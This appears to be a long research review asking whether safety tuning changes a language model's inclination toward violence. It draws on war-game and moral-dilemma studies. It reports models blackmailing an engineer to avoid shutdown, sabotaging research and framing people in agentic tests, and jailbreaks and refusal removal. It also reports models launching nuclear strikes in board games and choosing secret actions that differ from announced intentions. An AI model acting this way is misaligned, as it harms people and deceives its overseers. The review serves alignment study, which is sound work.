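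Preference tuning on a standard dataset then changed these opinions less. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, although the largest, on climate change, was 27 points. They argue that this is because the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets express nearly the same values. When they built pairs that differed clearly in values, preference tuning did change the models' opinions. Stating an opinion on immigration is very different from deciding on an air strike, but the explanation probably applies to both. If raters seldom compared a peaceful answer with a violent one, preference tuning would have had little effect on the model's general disposition toward violence, and instruction training may account for more of GPT-4's restraint.

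### Small changes can have large effects

A small change to a model can greatly change what it does. Even if tuning changes few tokens, uses little training data or alters the weights only slightly, it doesn't follow that the old inclination survives. In the war game, waiting and launching a nuclear strike may differ by only one token.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, measured this effect in mathematics by comparing a base model with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In one version, more than 98% of token positions showed almost no divergence from the base model. The team then had the base model write solutions to competition problems, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two diverged strongly. Replacing fewer than 4% of the tokens, about 38 per solution, raised accuracy from 8% to 25%, the trained model's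 own level. Putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into each of the trained model's solutions erased the whole gain, even though most of those tokens looked reasonable in context.

This case clearly shows that models can agree on 96% of tokens and still behave differently, though it did not involve preference tuning. The team found that supervised fine-tuning, the method behind instruction training, changes far more positions.

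Defenders fairly reply that where the two models diverged strongly, the trained model's first choice was usually already among the base model's top three, so training selected paths that the base model could have taken anyway. But this only shows that the ability to take those paths came from pretraining. If a general could order either talks or an air strike, most people would call the one he usually orders his inclination.

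The same distinction between ability and inclination appears in much of the literature. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training leaves the capability to generate harmful content in place and only makes such content less likely to appear. Almost everyone in this debate could accept that. A model's ability to produce harmful content is very little evidence that it is inclined to do so.

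In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, and ask how much shorter that program gets when it can use a pretrained model. Their tasks covered mathematics, translation and following instructions, and for some of them a 151-kilobyte program using a pretrained model was enough for strong performance. This supports the superficial alignment hypothesis as they define it, but their definition measures how much information a change takes, not how much it changes behaviour. An instruction such as "Never launch a nuclear weapon" takes up only about 30 bytes but could change a model's behaviour a great deal.

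*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) rejects the layer metaphor because tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and leaves no untouched core. That is a good reason to distrust the metaphor, but it doesn't settle how the tuned model behaves in a war game. Chen and colleagues, however, did get complete refusals on their benchmark from a detachable part.

### Millière's argument: missing deliberation

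Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, also calls alignment shallow. He accepts that tuning leaves unwanted capacities in place, but his main complaint is that it reinforces particular responses to particular kinds of prompt and gives the model no means of working out what to do when its norms conflict.

Millière notes that developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and that these norms can conflict. People face such conflicts too, as in W. D. Ross's example of a promise that someone can keep only by failing to prevent a serious accident. Most people can weigh the two duties and see that preventing the accident matters more. Millière argues that an ordinary language model has no comparable step, and that its answer depends on which disposition the prompt's wording activates most strongly. Training a model to refuse questions about bombs may well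 make it refuse questions about missiles too, but not a request that presents refusal as a failure to help someone in need. He thinks most successful jailbreaks exploit this.

Millière extends this view to models that write out their reasoning, which seem to be counterexamples. He cites cases in which DeepSeek R1's written reasoning raised a safety concern before the model complied anyway. These are individual cases from one early model, but later work supports the same view. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that in several partly aligned reasoning models, the internal signal for refusing drops abruptly at the end of the reasoning. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) disabled neurons that a model needed for reasoning, and its safety behaviour hardly changed, which suggests that its refusals did not depend on reasoning. Millière regards training models to reason explicitly about safety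 rules as promising but unproven.

In Millière's picture, a model in the war game has one disposition to play its assigned country well and another to avoid harm, and the briefing determines which one it acts on. This doesn't require a hidden violent drive. GPT-3.5 played more mildly without its written goals, which fits this picture but would also be expected if the model simply obeyed its goals. Millière's remedy wouldn't guarantee peace, because careful deliberation can still end in a decision to attack.

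### What the view predicts

The surface-layer view's boldest prediction is that, on tasks it doesn't refuse, a tuned model will choose violence about as often as its base model would if the base model understood the task and took it seriously. Any remaining restraint should depend on familiar phrasing and mostly disappear when a crisis no longer resembles anything in the tuning data. If Millière's argument is right, the tuned model's choices should instead shift with whichever norm the briefing stresses, sometimes toward too much caution.

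If tuning adds a surface layer, it should override a violent choice only late in the network. Chen and colleagues' adjustment to the last layer should then reproduce restraint in a war game as fully as it reproduced refusals.

If tuning adds only a surface layer, removing a model's refusals should bring back violent choices as well as compliance with harmful requests. If the model then explained how to build a bomb but still negotiated when it played a head of state, that would be a serious problem for this view.

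Further fine-tuning should undo the restraint quickly, even when the new data have nothing to do with violence, because a thin layer takes little training to disturb. The model should also drift back toward its base model's pattern of choices, a pull some researchers call "elasticity". A kind of aggression that the base model never showed would need a different explanation.

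## The view that tuning changes what the model is inclined to do

Even if a little further training undid a tuned model's restraint, it would not follow that the old inclination had survived underneath. The surface-layer view would take the reversal as a sign that it had, but tuning could have changed the inclination and the further training could have changed it back. Tempered glass can be reversed in this way. Manufacturers make it by heating ordinary glass and cooling its surface quickly, which makes it much harder to break. Reheating the pane and letting it cool slowly turns it back into ordinary glass, but this doesn't mean the tempered pane was as fragile as before. Tempering had changed the glass itself, whereas the packing inside Johnston's cup protects the cup without changing the glass.

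Human traits can change in both directions too. A man who gave up fighting at thirty may start again after some years in a violent prison, but his earlier peacefulness was still real. Reversal shows only that a trait depended on something that could change, as probably every trait does. How easily someone can reverse a model's restraint matters a great deal for safety, but it doesn't show whether the restraint was an inclination while it lasted.

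The argument that tuning changes a model's inclination rests on how the model behaves, as does Manley and Wasserman's account of dispositions. Suppose a base model and its tuned version each play a hundred crises unlike anything in the tuning data. If the base model chooses violence in 20 of them and the tuned model in 3, the tuned model is less disposed to violence, whatever mechanism inside the network is responsible.

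As stated, the argument is a bit too easy, because a model that declined to play all hundred games would also count as peaceful. The cases have to be ones in which the model does the task. They also have to be unlike the training data, which outsiders can seldom check because developers rarely publish those data. The view therefore depends on the empirical claims that tuned models have inclinations that carry over between situations and that tuning can change those inclinations.

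### Do tuned models have stable inclinations?

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) applies the same standard to dozens of models, counting a measured disposition as a trait only if it reappears when the questions, framing or task change. According to the paper, most of the profiles researchers have drawn up do badly by this standard.

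*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) provides more favourable evidence. It offered 20 tuned models pairs of tasks and made each model carry out the one it chose. For example, a model could choose between alphabetising 10 words or 20, or between writing 10 crossword clues or 20. When tedious and creative work required the same length of output, models usually picked the shorter job more often for the tedious work. Models also had strong and fairly similar preferences about which kinds of question to answer, with a median correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models.

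More capable models were less likely to choose in circles, preferring A to B, B to C and then C to A. This trend was less robust for workplace tasks, where it was no longer statistically significant after Wang and colleagues excluded models that strongly favoured an option because of its position. None of the experiments concerned violence. The study is good evidence that tuned models can have stable inclinations, but it included no base models for comparison, so it isn't good evidence that tuning produced them.

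Similarly, *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) found that in higher-stakes decisions, most of the tested models stayed similarly cautious relative to one another across navigation, medical triage and finance. Prompts can still matter more than the model. *EigenBench* (2025) gave five models five instructions to adopt a persona, such as utilitarian or corporate, and scored their behaviour. The instructions accounted for 79% of the variation in scores and the choice of model for 21%. If the same were true of violence, tuning could have made a real difference to a model's inclination, and the prompt could still account for about four times as much of the variation in behaviour as the choice of model.

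### Training on advice, testing on blackmail

A model's stable inclination might come entirely from pretraining. The best evidence that later training can change it, even in situations very different from those used in the training, comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a failure of Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where the model works as an autonomous agent and has a goal and an unethical way to reach it. It might learn that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair. The three tests offer chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research and frame someone for a crime, so they measure misconduct but not violence.

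On average, the model misbehaved in 22% of runs. Kutasov and colleagues first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios built like the tests, and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. The rate fell only to 15%. They then produced new transcripts with an added instruction that encouraged the assistant to think about its values, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant turned down the unethical option in both sets, but explained why more often in the second. Training on the second set lowered the rate to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

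In another dataset, users described dilemmas in which they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round oversight, and the assistant gave careful advice. None of the examples involved agents. Training on this dataset also reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, with one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of imitation tests. Most of the benefit came from a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

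The advice-trained model also did best overall on a separate automated audit of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the tests had suppressed the behaviour the tests measured, but had not reduced misbehaviour on held-out audits. Anthropic's released models seem to show the same difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on imitations of the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations very different from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

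The changed-inclination view depends on this kind of transfer. Advising a user and deciding what to do with a colleague's secret share little in format or opening words, but many of the same considerations apply to both. A defender of the surface-layer view could say that the model had merely learned to write a paragraph of moral reasoning before it acts, and that this paragraph steers the rest. The transcripts partly fit this explanation. Before the training, a typical model called blackmail an "ethical gray area" and went ahead. Afterwards, one went through five options and accepted the shutdown. But if a model reliably weighs its options and acts on the result, it is doing what Millière thought ordinary language models could not do, and if that is only a surface habit, very little would count as an inclination.

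The result bears less directly on preference tuning, because most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, as instruction training does. The one clue about preference data comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who got an even worse outcome than the drop to 15% when they picked their training transcripts using the preference model from Anthropic's own RLHF. They think this preference model was poor at recognising good behaviour in such situations. A reward model that scores blackmail wrongly may well do the same for military decisions such as a naval blockade.

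### Why the transfer sometimes fails

Seven months later, a colleague at the same company was more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a related finding that when models had picked up bad behaviour from narrow training, later fine-tuning repaired them only in chat-like settings.

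Tuning has also had successes. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Kutasov and colleagues got both outcomes from the same model. Training on the right choice barely carried over to new cases of the same kind, while training on good reasons carried over to a different kind of task. The effect of tuning therefore depends on what the model is trained on, and evidence about Claude in 2026 may not apply to the models in the war game.

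Kutasov and colleagues trace Claude 4's failures to a gap in its safety training, which was nearly all ordinary chat. They believe that when the model had to act as an agent with tools, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and drew on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in stories. GPT-4 and Claude 2 came out earlier, so their safety training probably had the same gap. Yet they launched no nuclear weapons in the neutral scenario. Either their restraint carried over to an unfamiliar game, or picking from a printed list of actions was so similar to answering a question in a chat that the gap didn't matter.

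In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the story had a different name than when it was called "Claude". This is some evidence against the changed-inclination view, because a general inclination against sabotage shouldn't depend on the AI's name.

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes a method that would suit this problem. It trains models on one value at a time, by DPO or supervised fine-tuning, and measures how far each kind of training shifts the model's adherence to every other value. If restraint in war games were tested but never trained, the results would show which kinds of tuning affect it.

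### One life for five

*CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about violence itself. The researchers gave ten small and medium-sized tuned models 90 moral dilemmas, many of which involve choosing whether to hurt or kill someone to prevent greater harm. Each dilemma came both with and without an explicit ranking of moral rules. One ranking put reducing total harm to humans first, and another put a ban on directly hurting a person above reducing total harm. The researchers shuffled the order of the options so that a habit of picking the first one could not produce a consistent result.

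When the prompt contained no ranking, nine of the ten models made choices that best matched the ranking with the ban at the top. The exception, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, came closest to minimizing total harm.

In four of the dilemmas, one death would prevent five. When the model could pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people toward one, all ten models pulled it in more than 90% of runs. When it had to push a large person off a footbridge to stop the trolley, nine of the ten declined in more than half of the runs, even with explicit instructions to minimize the number of people harmed. The models also followed those instructions far less often when they had to throw someone out of an overcrowded lifeboat or kill a healthy patient for organs.

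Refusals can't account for this pattern. Nine of the models refused fewer than 2.6% of prompts, although the tenth, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, refused 19%. The bias toward inaction that Cheung and colleagues found doesn't fully explain it either, because the same models readily pulled the lever. The models seem to follow a decision rule that counts so heavily against directly hurting a person that it often overrides an order.

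Singh and colleagues think that safety training taught the models which outputs earn low rewards, and that the models avoid those outputs regardless of the instructions. If they are right, the models behave as if they had a principle against killing but have only a learned aversion to certain kinds of answer.

The two explanations differ less than they seem to. An aversion that appears in dilemmas set on a footbridge, in a lifeboat and in an operating theatre is already a disposition. The remaining question is whether the model is averse to hurting someone or to writing something that reads like hurting someone. Researchers could test this by describing the push from the footbridge in bland terms and the effects of pulling the lever in gory ones. A model that responds to the act would still pull the lever and refuse to push, while one that responds to the wording would push and refuse to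 pull the lever.

The answer matters for the war game because launching a missile is physically much more like pulling a lever than pushing someone off a bridge. If the models mainly avoid direct bodily harm, that would do little to stop a nuclear launch, and GPT-4's record would need another explanation. If they avoid whatever sounds violent, the words "nuclear strike" might be enough to make them avoid one. This second explanation fits the war game better, but it also suggests that a model might approve the same strike if a euphemism were used for it.

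It is also unclear how much tuning contributes to this pattern. People treat the lever and the push differently too, and a base model's training data probably includes thousands of discussions of the trolley problem. Singh and colleagues attribute the pattern to RLHF because it fits what safety training rewards. That is plausible, but they tested no base models, so they did not measure RLHF's effect.

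Their overall totals are harder to interpret than the four matched dilemmas. In 14.0% to 27.4% of cases, depending on the model, the most likely choice went against the specified ranking both before and after the model saw it. Not all of these choices were too gentle. Command-R 7B, instructed to put human safety first, chose to push a maintenance worker off a ledge to save four robots, on the grounds that the robots could rescue people later. The models also switched to the instructed choice in roughly half of all cases, which is hard to reconcile with their average scores rising by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

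### If the inclination really changed

If this view is right, a tuned model should remain milder than its base model in crises with unfamiliar weapons and no mention of safety, provided that both models understand the situation. Its choices should also depend on the consequences. It should be more willing to strike when a strike would kill few people, and it should act to recall missiles already in flight. A hint that the crisis is only a test shouldn't change its judgement much.

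If this view is right, researchers who look inside the network should find that tuning changed the computation that compares the options, even on prompts that trigger nothing like a refusal. Adjusting the last layer was enough to reproduce Llama-2's refusals, but it should not be enough to reproduce the model's restraint in a war game.

If this view is right, removing a model's refusals should make it much more willing to explain how to build a bomb, but should barely change how it acts when playing a head of state. If it began launching missiles about as often as its base model, that would be evidence against the view, unless removing the refusals had also damaged its ability to weigh consequences.

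The view is consistent with a model becoming aggressive after fine-tuning on aggressive examples. But if the view is right, harmless training on subjects like cookery or accounting should leave most of the restraint in place. If the model instead quickly returned to the base model's pattern of choices after harmless training, that would be much better evidence for the surface-layer view than aggression after aggressive training.

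The most demanding test is a prompt that tells the model to play a brutal dictator. If tuning changed a general inclination, the tuned model's dictator should be at least a little less violent than the base model's. If the two dictators are equally violent, tuning has probably changed only which character the model plays when the prompt doesn't assign one.

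## The view that tuning selects a character the base model could already play

The character view starts from the fact that a language model can write as many people besides the assistant, which is why a tuned model can play a dictator. To predict text well, a base model must be able to continue a diplomat's memoir or a terrorist's manifesto as its author would. It therefore has no single level of aggression, because each character has its own and the prompt determines which characters are likely. Tuning makes one character, a considerate assistant, far more likely than the rest.

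### An average over characters

Write c for a character. The chance that a base model launches a missile in a given crisis is then

P(launch | prompt) = sum over c of P(c | prompt) · P(launch | c, prompt)

Suppose a briefing leads the model to write as a cautious official 90% of the time and as a warlord 10% of the time. The official launches in 1.2% of cases and the warlord in 60%. The model's overall launch rate is then 7.08%, the rate from the war game. If the briefing read more like a thriller and made the two characters equally likely, the overall rate would be 30.6%, with no change to the network.

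If tuning changes only how likely each character is, and cuts the warlord's probability to one in a thousand, the launch rate falls to about 1.3%. It can't go below 1.2%, because the official launches that often. GPT-4 never launched a nuclear strike in the war game, so selection alone explains its record only if the base model could already play someone who almost never launches. Otherwise, tuning must also have changed the character it selected.

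On this account, the base model's disposition is just an average that changes with the prompt, so both rival views are wrong to assume that the model had a single violent inclination for refusals to cover or tuning to reduce. GPT-4-Base's reasoning in the war game ranged from the opening of *Star Wars* to a wish for world peace before a nuclear attack, which looks more like scraps of several documents than the reasoning of one aggressive player.

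### From simulators to persona selection

The best-known early statement of this view is *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous researcher janus. It compares a base model to the laws of physics, which govern people with opposite goals but have no goals themselves. It argues that a network trained only to predict can similarly simulate agents with any aims, and that it would be a mistake to attribute those aims to the network.

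The essay also argues that there is no agent with its own goals behind the roles. Pretraining never rewards the network for what follows from its own writing, so nothing trains it to care about consequences. This is a good argument about base models, but it doesn't apply to RLHF, which rewards the model for what it writes.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, add that a base model doesn't commit to one role. In their example, a chatbot playing twenty questions says it has thought of an object, answers the questions and then names the object. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits the same answers, because it had never picked one. Similarly, a base model halfway through a crisis scenario may not have committed to whether its president is bluffing or a fanatic, so two continuations from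 the same point could differ.

Shanahan and colleagues conclude that there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice" of a base model. A jailbroken chatbot's threats show that the network can support unpleasant characters, but they don't expose its real nature. This directly challenges the surface-layer view. But the argument is mainly about base models, and Shanahan and colleagues say the distinction between the network and its characters may start to break down after reinforcement learning.

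Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the idea to tuned models, using "persona" to mean a character. They propose that each training example is evidence about what sort of person the assistant is, and that training makes the assistant more like someone who would give the answer in the example. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports a related effect, in which the traits of human characters in stories carried over to the assistant after fine-tuning.

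Some of the assistant's habits also seem to come from fiction. When Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a line about a secret goal, the model went on to write that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that Claude's later training encouraged that goal.

### The assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the assistant inside three tuned open models, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to leviathan, and answer 240 questions under five different prompts per role. They averaged the network's internal activations over the answers in each role, and did the same for answers the model gave as itself. The axis is a simple difference:

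assistant axis = average activation as the default assistant − average activation across the roles

A model's position along this axis measures how much it is writing as its usual assistant at that moment. The axis is also close to the direction along which the roles differ most, with reviewers and consultants at one end and ghosts and bards at the other.

The character view requires some version of this axis to exist before tuning, and apparently one does. Lu and colleagues took the axis from tuned models, added it to the activations of two base models, and had the base models complete phrases such as "My job is to". The base models then wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often about a religious purpose. The axis seems to have become associated with being an AI later.

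The researchers ran simulated conversations of up to 15 turns to find out what moves a model away from the assistant. Coding and writing help kept the models near the assistant end. Conversations that resembled therapy, or in which the user pressed the model about its own consciousness, moved them away. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous answer. *ContextEcho* (2026), which tested 23 models from ten organisations on long coding sessions, gives reason to doubt that coding always keeps models near the assistant end. Some drifted almost at once and one hardly at all. The drift was concentrated in how models described themselves and in their tone.

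Harmful output sometimes followed. Lu and colleagues had models play a role and answer an innocent question, then made a harmful request, such as for help with a ransomware attack. The further the first answer was from the assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Squared, these correlations mean that distance from the assistant accounted for only about 15% to 27% of the variation. Models whose first answers were closest to the assistant very rarely gave harmful ones. The role mattered too. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

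A model's position on the axis also has some causal effect on its behavior. When the researchers kept activations in Qwen and Llama from falling below the assistant's typical level, harmful answers to role-based jailbreaks dropped by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on ability tests. These findings concern assistance and general harmfulness, not violent choices in a task. A model playing a head of state could be far from the assistant on the axis and still prefer negotiation.

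### Where the assistant gets its character

If tuning selects from what pretraining supplies, brutal characters should appear early in pretraining and survive tuning. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, tested this on OLMo-3-7B, a model with public checkpoints. They compared the model's activations when it wrote about a character who meant harm with those when it wrote about a harmless one, and treated the difference as an "evil" direction. This direction appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Directions taken from these early checkpoints still made the fully tuned model write more malicious answers.

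The same study comes unusually close to isolating the effect of preference tuning. Pushing the model along the evil direction had at least as much effect after instruction training as before. The effect shrank after DPO, and later reinforcement learning on checkable tasks reduced it only a little more. So preference tuning left the direction in place but made the model harder to move along it. That fits the selection view, though a changed inclination might look the same inside the model. The scores measured malice in general, such as advice to keep the cash from a neighbour's lost wallet, rather than violence in particular.

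Pretraining data should also affect how the assistant behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other. They then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. These scenarios covered deception, power-seeking and similar misconduct, and none was designed to measure violence.

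| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added bad examples | 51% | 40% |
| Added good examples | 9% | 6% |

The last column is more persuasive because the researchers had written no documents for those scenarios. Good examples still had a large effect there, while bad ones had none. The model trained on good examples and the one trained on ordinary text went through the same instruction training and DPO. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the first chose misaligned actions 9% of the time and the second 34%.

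After tuning, the model pretrained on examples of AIs behaving badly behaved better than the one pretrained on ordinary text. This is hard to reconcile with a simple view that the assistant copies the AIs it has read about. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier for tuning to target. They trained each model only once. Their tuning data dealt mainly with misuse and toxicity rather than the misconduct in the scenarios, so better-matched data might have closed the gap.

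Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that such influence can be fragile. They trained models on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers of trading ships who follow an egalitarian charter. After fine-tuning on examples where the charter and profit favoured the same choice, one model followed the charter 90% of the time when the two conflicted. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that clearly favoured profit reduced this to 13%. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so the character it claimed to have was a poor guide to its choices.

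*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) suggests that the assistant may be a patchwork of many speakers' values. This is probably more accurate than the idea that tuning selects a single character. A patchwork assistant could have a doctor's reluctance to hurt a patient and a strategist's attitude to a missile strike.

### The ruthless general

Suppose a prompt tells a tuned model to play a ruthless general who despises hesitation, and the model orders a nuclear strike. The prompt changed the character the network plays, and the ruthlessness belongs to that character. The network's disposition hasn't changed, because its weights are the same and it was already disposed to order strikes when told to play such a general. In the same way, Kittle's metal rod is disposed to break at 10 kelvin even while it lies in a warm kitchen.

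A base model playing a violent character is only partly like an actor playing Macbeth, who isn't murderous himself. We judge actors by their lives offstage, and a base model has no such life. Macbeth's dagger is also a prop, whereas an agent with access to email or a bank account can do real damage while playing a role, as Shanahan and colleagues point out. If a model playing a general sends orders to real launchers, the harm is the same whether the ruthlessness belongs to the model or to the character.

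In a tuned model, the assistant is a little like an actor's offstage self. A prompt to play a general might therefore produce the assistant imitating a general, or it might produce the general directly. Lu and colleagues saw a similar difference. Models told to be a lawyer or a debugger often kept calling themselves language models, but when the researchers steered them away from the assistant, they more often claimed other identities, some with human names and careers. *Many Are My Names* (2026) suggests that the switch from assistant to role-play may partly use the same mechanisms as the switch from assistant to story.

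The assistant's impression of a violent character may well be milder. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, Llama played an eco-extremist who promotes violence and suggested vandalism and cyberattacks against harmful businesses. When steered toward the assistant, it still answered the question but recommended boycotts. A model can also drift out of a role during a conversation. Qwen, told to be a broker of insider information, returned to the assistant's range after enough ordinary how-to questions, and then refused a request about fake passports half the time. A model playing a general might similarly become easier to reason with after a long discussion of fuel supplies.

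The general's strike is therefore direct evidence of what someone who controls the prompt can make the model do, but only weak evidence of what the model does by default. War-game studies should measure both.

### Can the view fit any result?

Advocates of this view can explain awkward findings in ways that are each plausible but together leave rather little that could prove the view wrong. They can say that the assistant made a model's peaceful choices, and that some other character had taken over when it launched a missile. Marks and colleagues explain several other findings similarly. Models sometimes state that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, a mistake few educated people would make, and Marks and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited ability to play its part. Claude Haiku 4.5 denied that 3 + 5 = 8 and then affirmed it, which they attribute to contradictory ideas about the assistant.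 Strings of near-gibberish can make models comply with harmful requests, and they compare this to changing what a character does by getting the story's author drunk.

To avoid this, researchers need to identify the character before looking at the violence. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* defines a persona as something that, together with the situation, predicts behaviour. A researcher could infer the character from a model's answers on unrelated subjects, or from its position on the assistant axis, and then predict whether the model will launch. If that prediction is no better than one based on the scenario alone, the idea of a character adds nothing.

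### What would count against it

*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) derives a general test from persona selection. If the view is right, researchers should be able to understand much of a tuned model's behaviour by questioning its base model. To apply this to violence, they could give the base model sample conversations with a considerate assistant, then put it through the same crises as the tuned model. The two should show about the same restraint. If the base model understood the game and still launched far more often, tuning must have added something.

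This view also predicts that, if 7.08% is an average over officials and warlords, most of a base model's simulated leaders will launch almost no strikes and a few will launch many. An even spread would suggest a single inclination toward violence, or inattention. Because one strike provokes another, researchers would have to compare the leaders' behavior before anyone had fired.

On the strictest version of the view, tuning changes only which character is speaking, so a tuned model should play a dictator as brutally, and continue a war novel as bloodily, as its base model does. Marks and colleagues report evidence against this version. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to decide between a probability problem and a plan to poison a city's water. When the model continued the message, the coin selected the probability problem 88% of the time and the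 poisoning plan 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, its base model usually gave the two results about even odds. The tuned model also always changed the subject when given the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, even when the text wasn't part of a conversation.

Marks and colleagues suggest that the assistant's traits may carry over to other characters. They may be right, but if the traits carry over to every character, the network as a whole has become milder. The view that tuning selects a character is then hard to distinguish from the claim that tuning changed the network's inclination.

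Further training offers a sharper test of the character view. If examples of bad conduct are evidence about who the assistant is, training on a narrow set of them should sometimes change the whole character. This seems to happen in emergent misalignment, where training on insecure code produces broad misconduct. It would be hard for the character view to explain a model that became violent after such training but otherwise remained the same considerate assistant.

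## Does restraint hold across situations when the model is not refusing?

Some models that decline to discuss a nuclear strike will order one as a move in a game. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use, but all nine models in the study took part when the same decision was a move in an academic board game.

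Tasks like this separate the three views better than requests for dangerous help do, because any restraint has to appear in the model's choices. If the surface-layer view is right, little restraint should remain. If the changed-inclination view is right, restraint should hold up in unfamiliar crises. If the character view is right, it should depend on whom the prompt asks the model to play. The recent studies of such tasks show how steady trained models' restraint is, but they can't measure how much tuning changed it because they include no base models.

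### A strike on a defenceless opponent

In Touchent's game, two invented nations, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource. The first nine rounds are fixed. In the tenth and last, the model advises Alpha and picks a level of pressure from 0 (pass) to 10 (nuclear launch). A launch eliminates Beta, which can't retaliate, and wins Alpha the game. The prompt states that Alpha's leadership expects a win, and doesn't mention civilians or ethics. In one version Alpha is losing badly and can win only by launching, in another the sides are level, and in the third Alpha is far ahead and will win without launching. The table gives launch rates for five of the models over 30 runs in English.

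| Model | Alpha losing | Level | Alpha winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Opus behaved as if only necessity justified a launch. GPT-5.2 launched every time, even when it had already won, on the grounds that this removed the remaining uncertainty at no risk. Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched almost as often.

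GPT-5.2 may still have an inclination against nuclear war. The prompt never mentions people, and a model that gives great weight to deaths might reasonably find none in a board game, just as people who capture every pawn in chess aren't showing a disposition to kill.

Claude's restraint also varied with language. In Japanese, Sonnet's launch rate fell from 93% to 17% when the sides were level, and from 40% to zero when Alpha was winning. Touchent then gave Sonnet the English prompt with Alpha winning and told it which language to reason in. It launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and in 37% when reasoning in Japanese. The prompt was otherwise the same, so a loose translation can't explain the difference. Oddly, telling Sonnet to reason in English raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%.

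In the 30 ordinary English runs with Alpha winning, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs where the reasoning it wrote before choosing contained moral vocabulary, and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. Touchent picked the vocabulary after reading the reasoning, so this result is exploratory. It suggests that Sonnet can give considerable weight to deaths when it mentions them in its reasoning, but that it often doesn't mention them. With the same weights, Sonnet is disposed to launch in one setting and to hold back in another, like Kittle's metal rod.

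### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put the models in a much more detailed crisis simulation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation and forecast the other's move. They then announced an intention and, at the same time, secretly chose an action that didn't have to match it.

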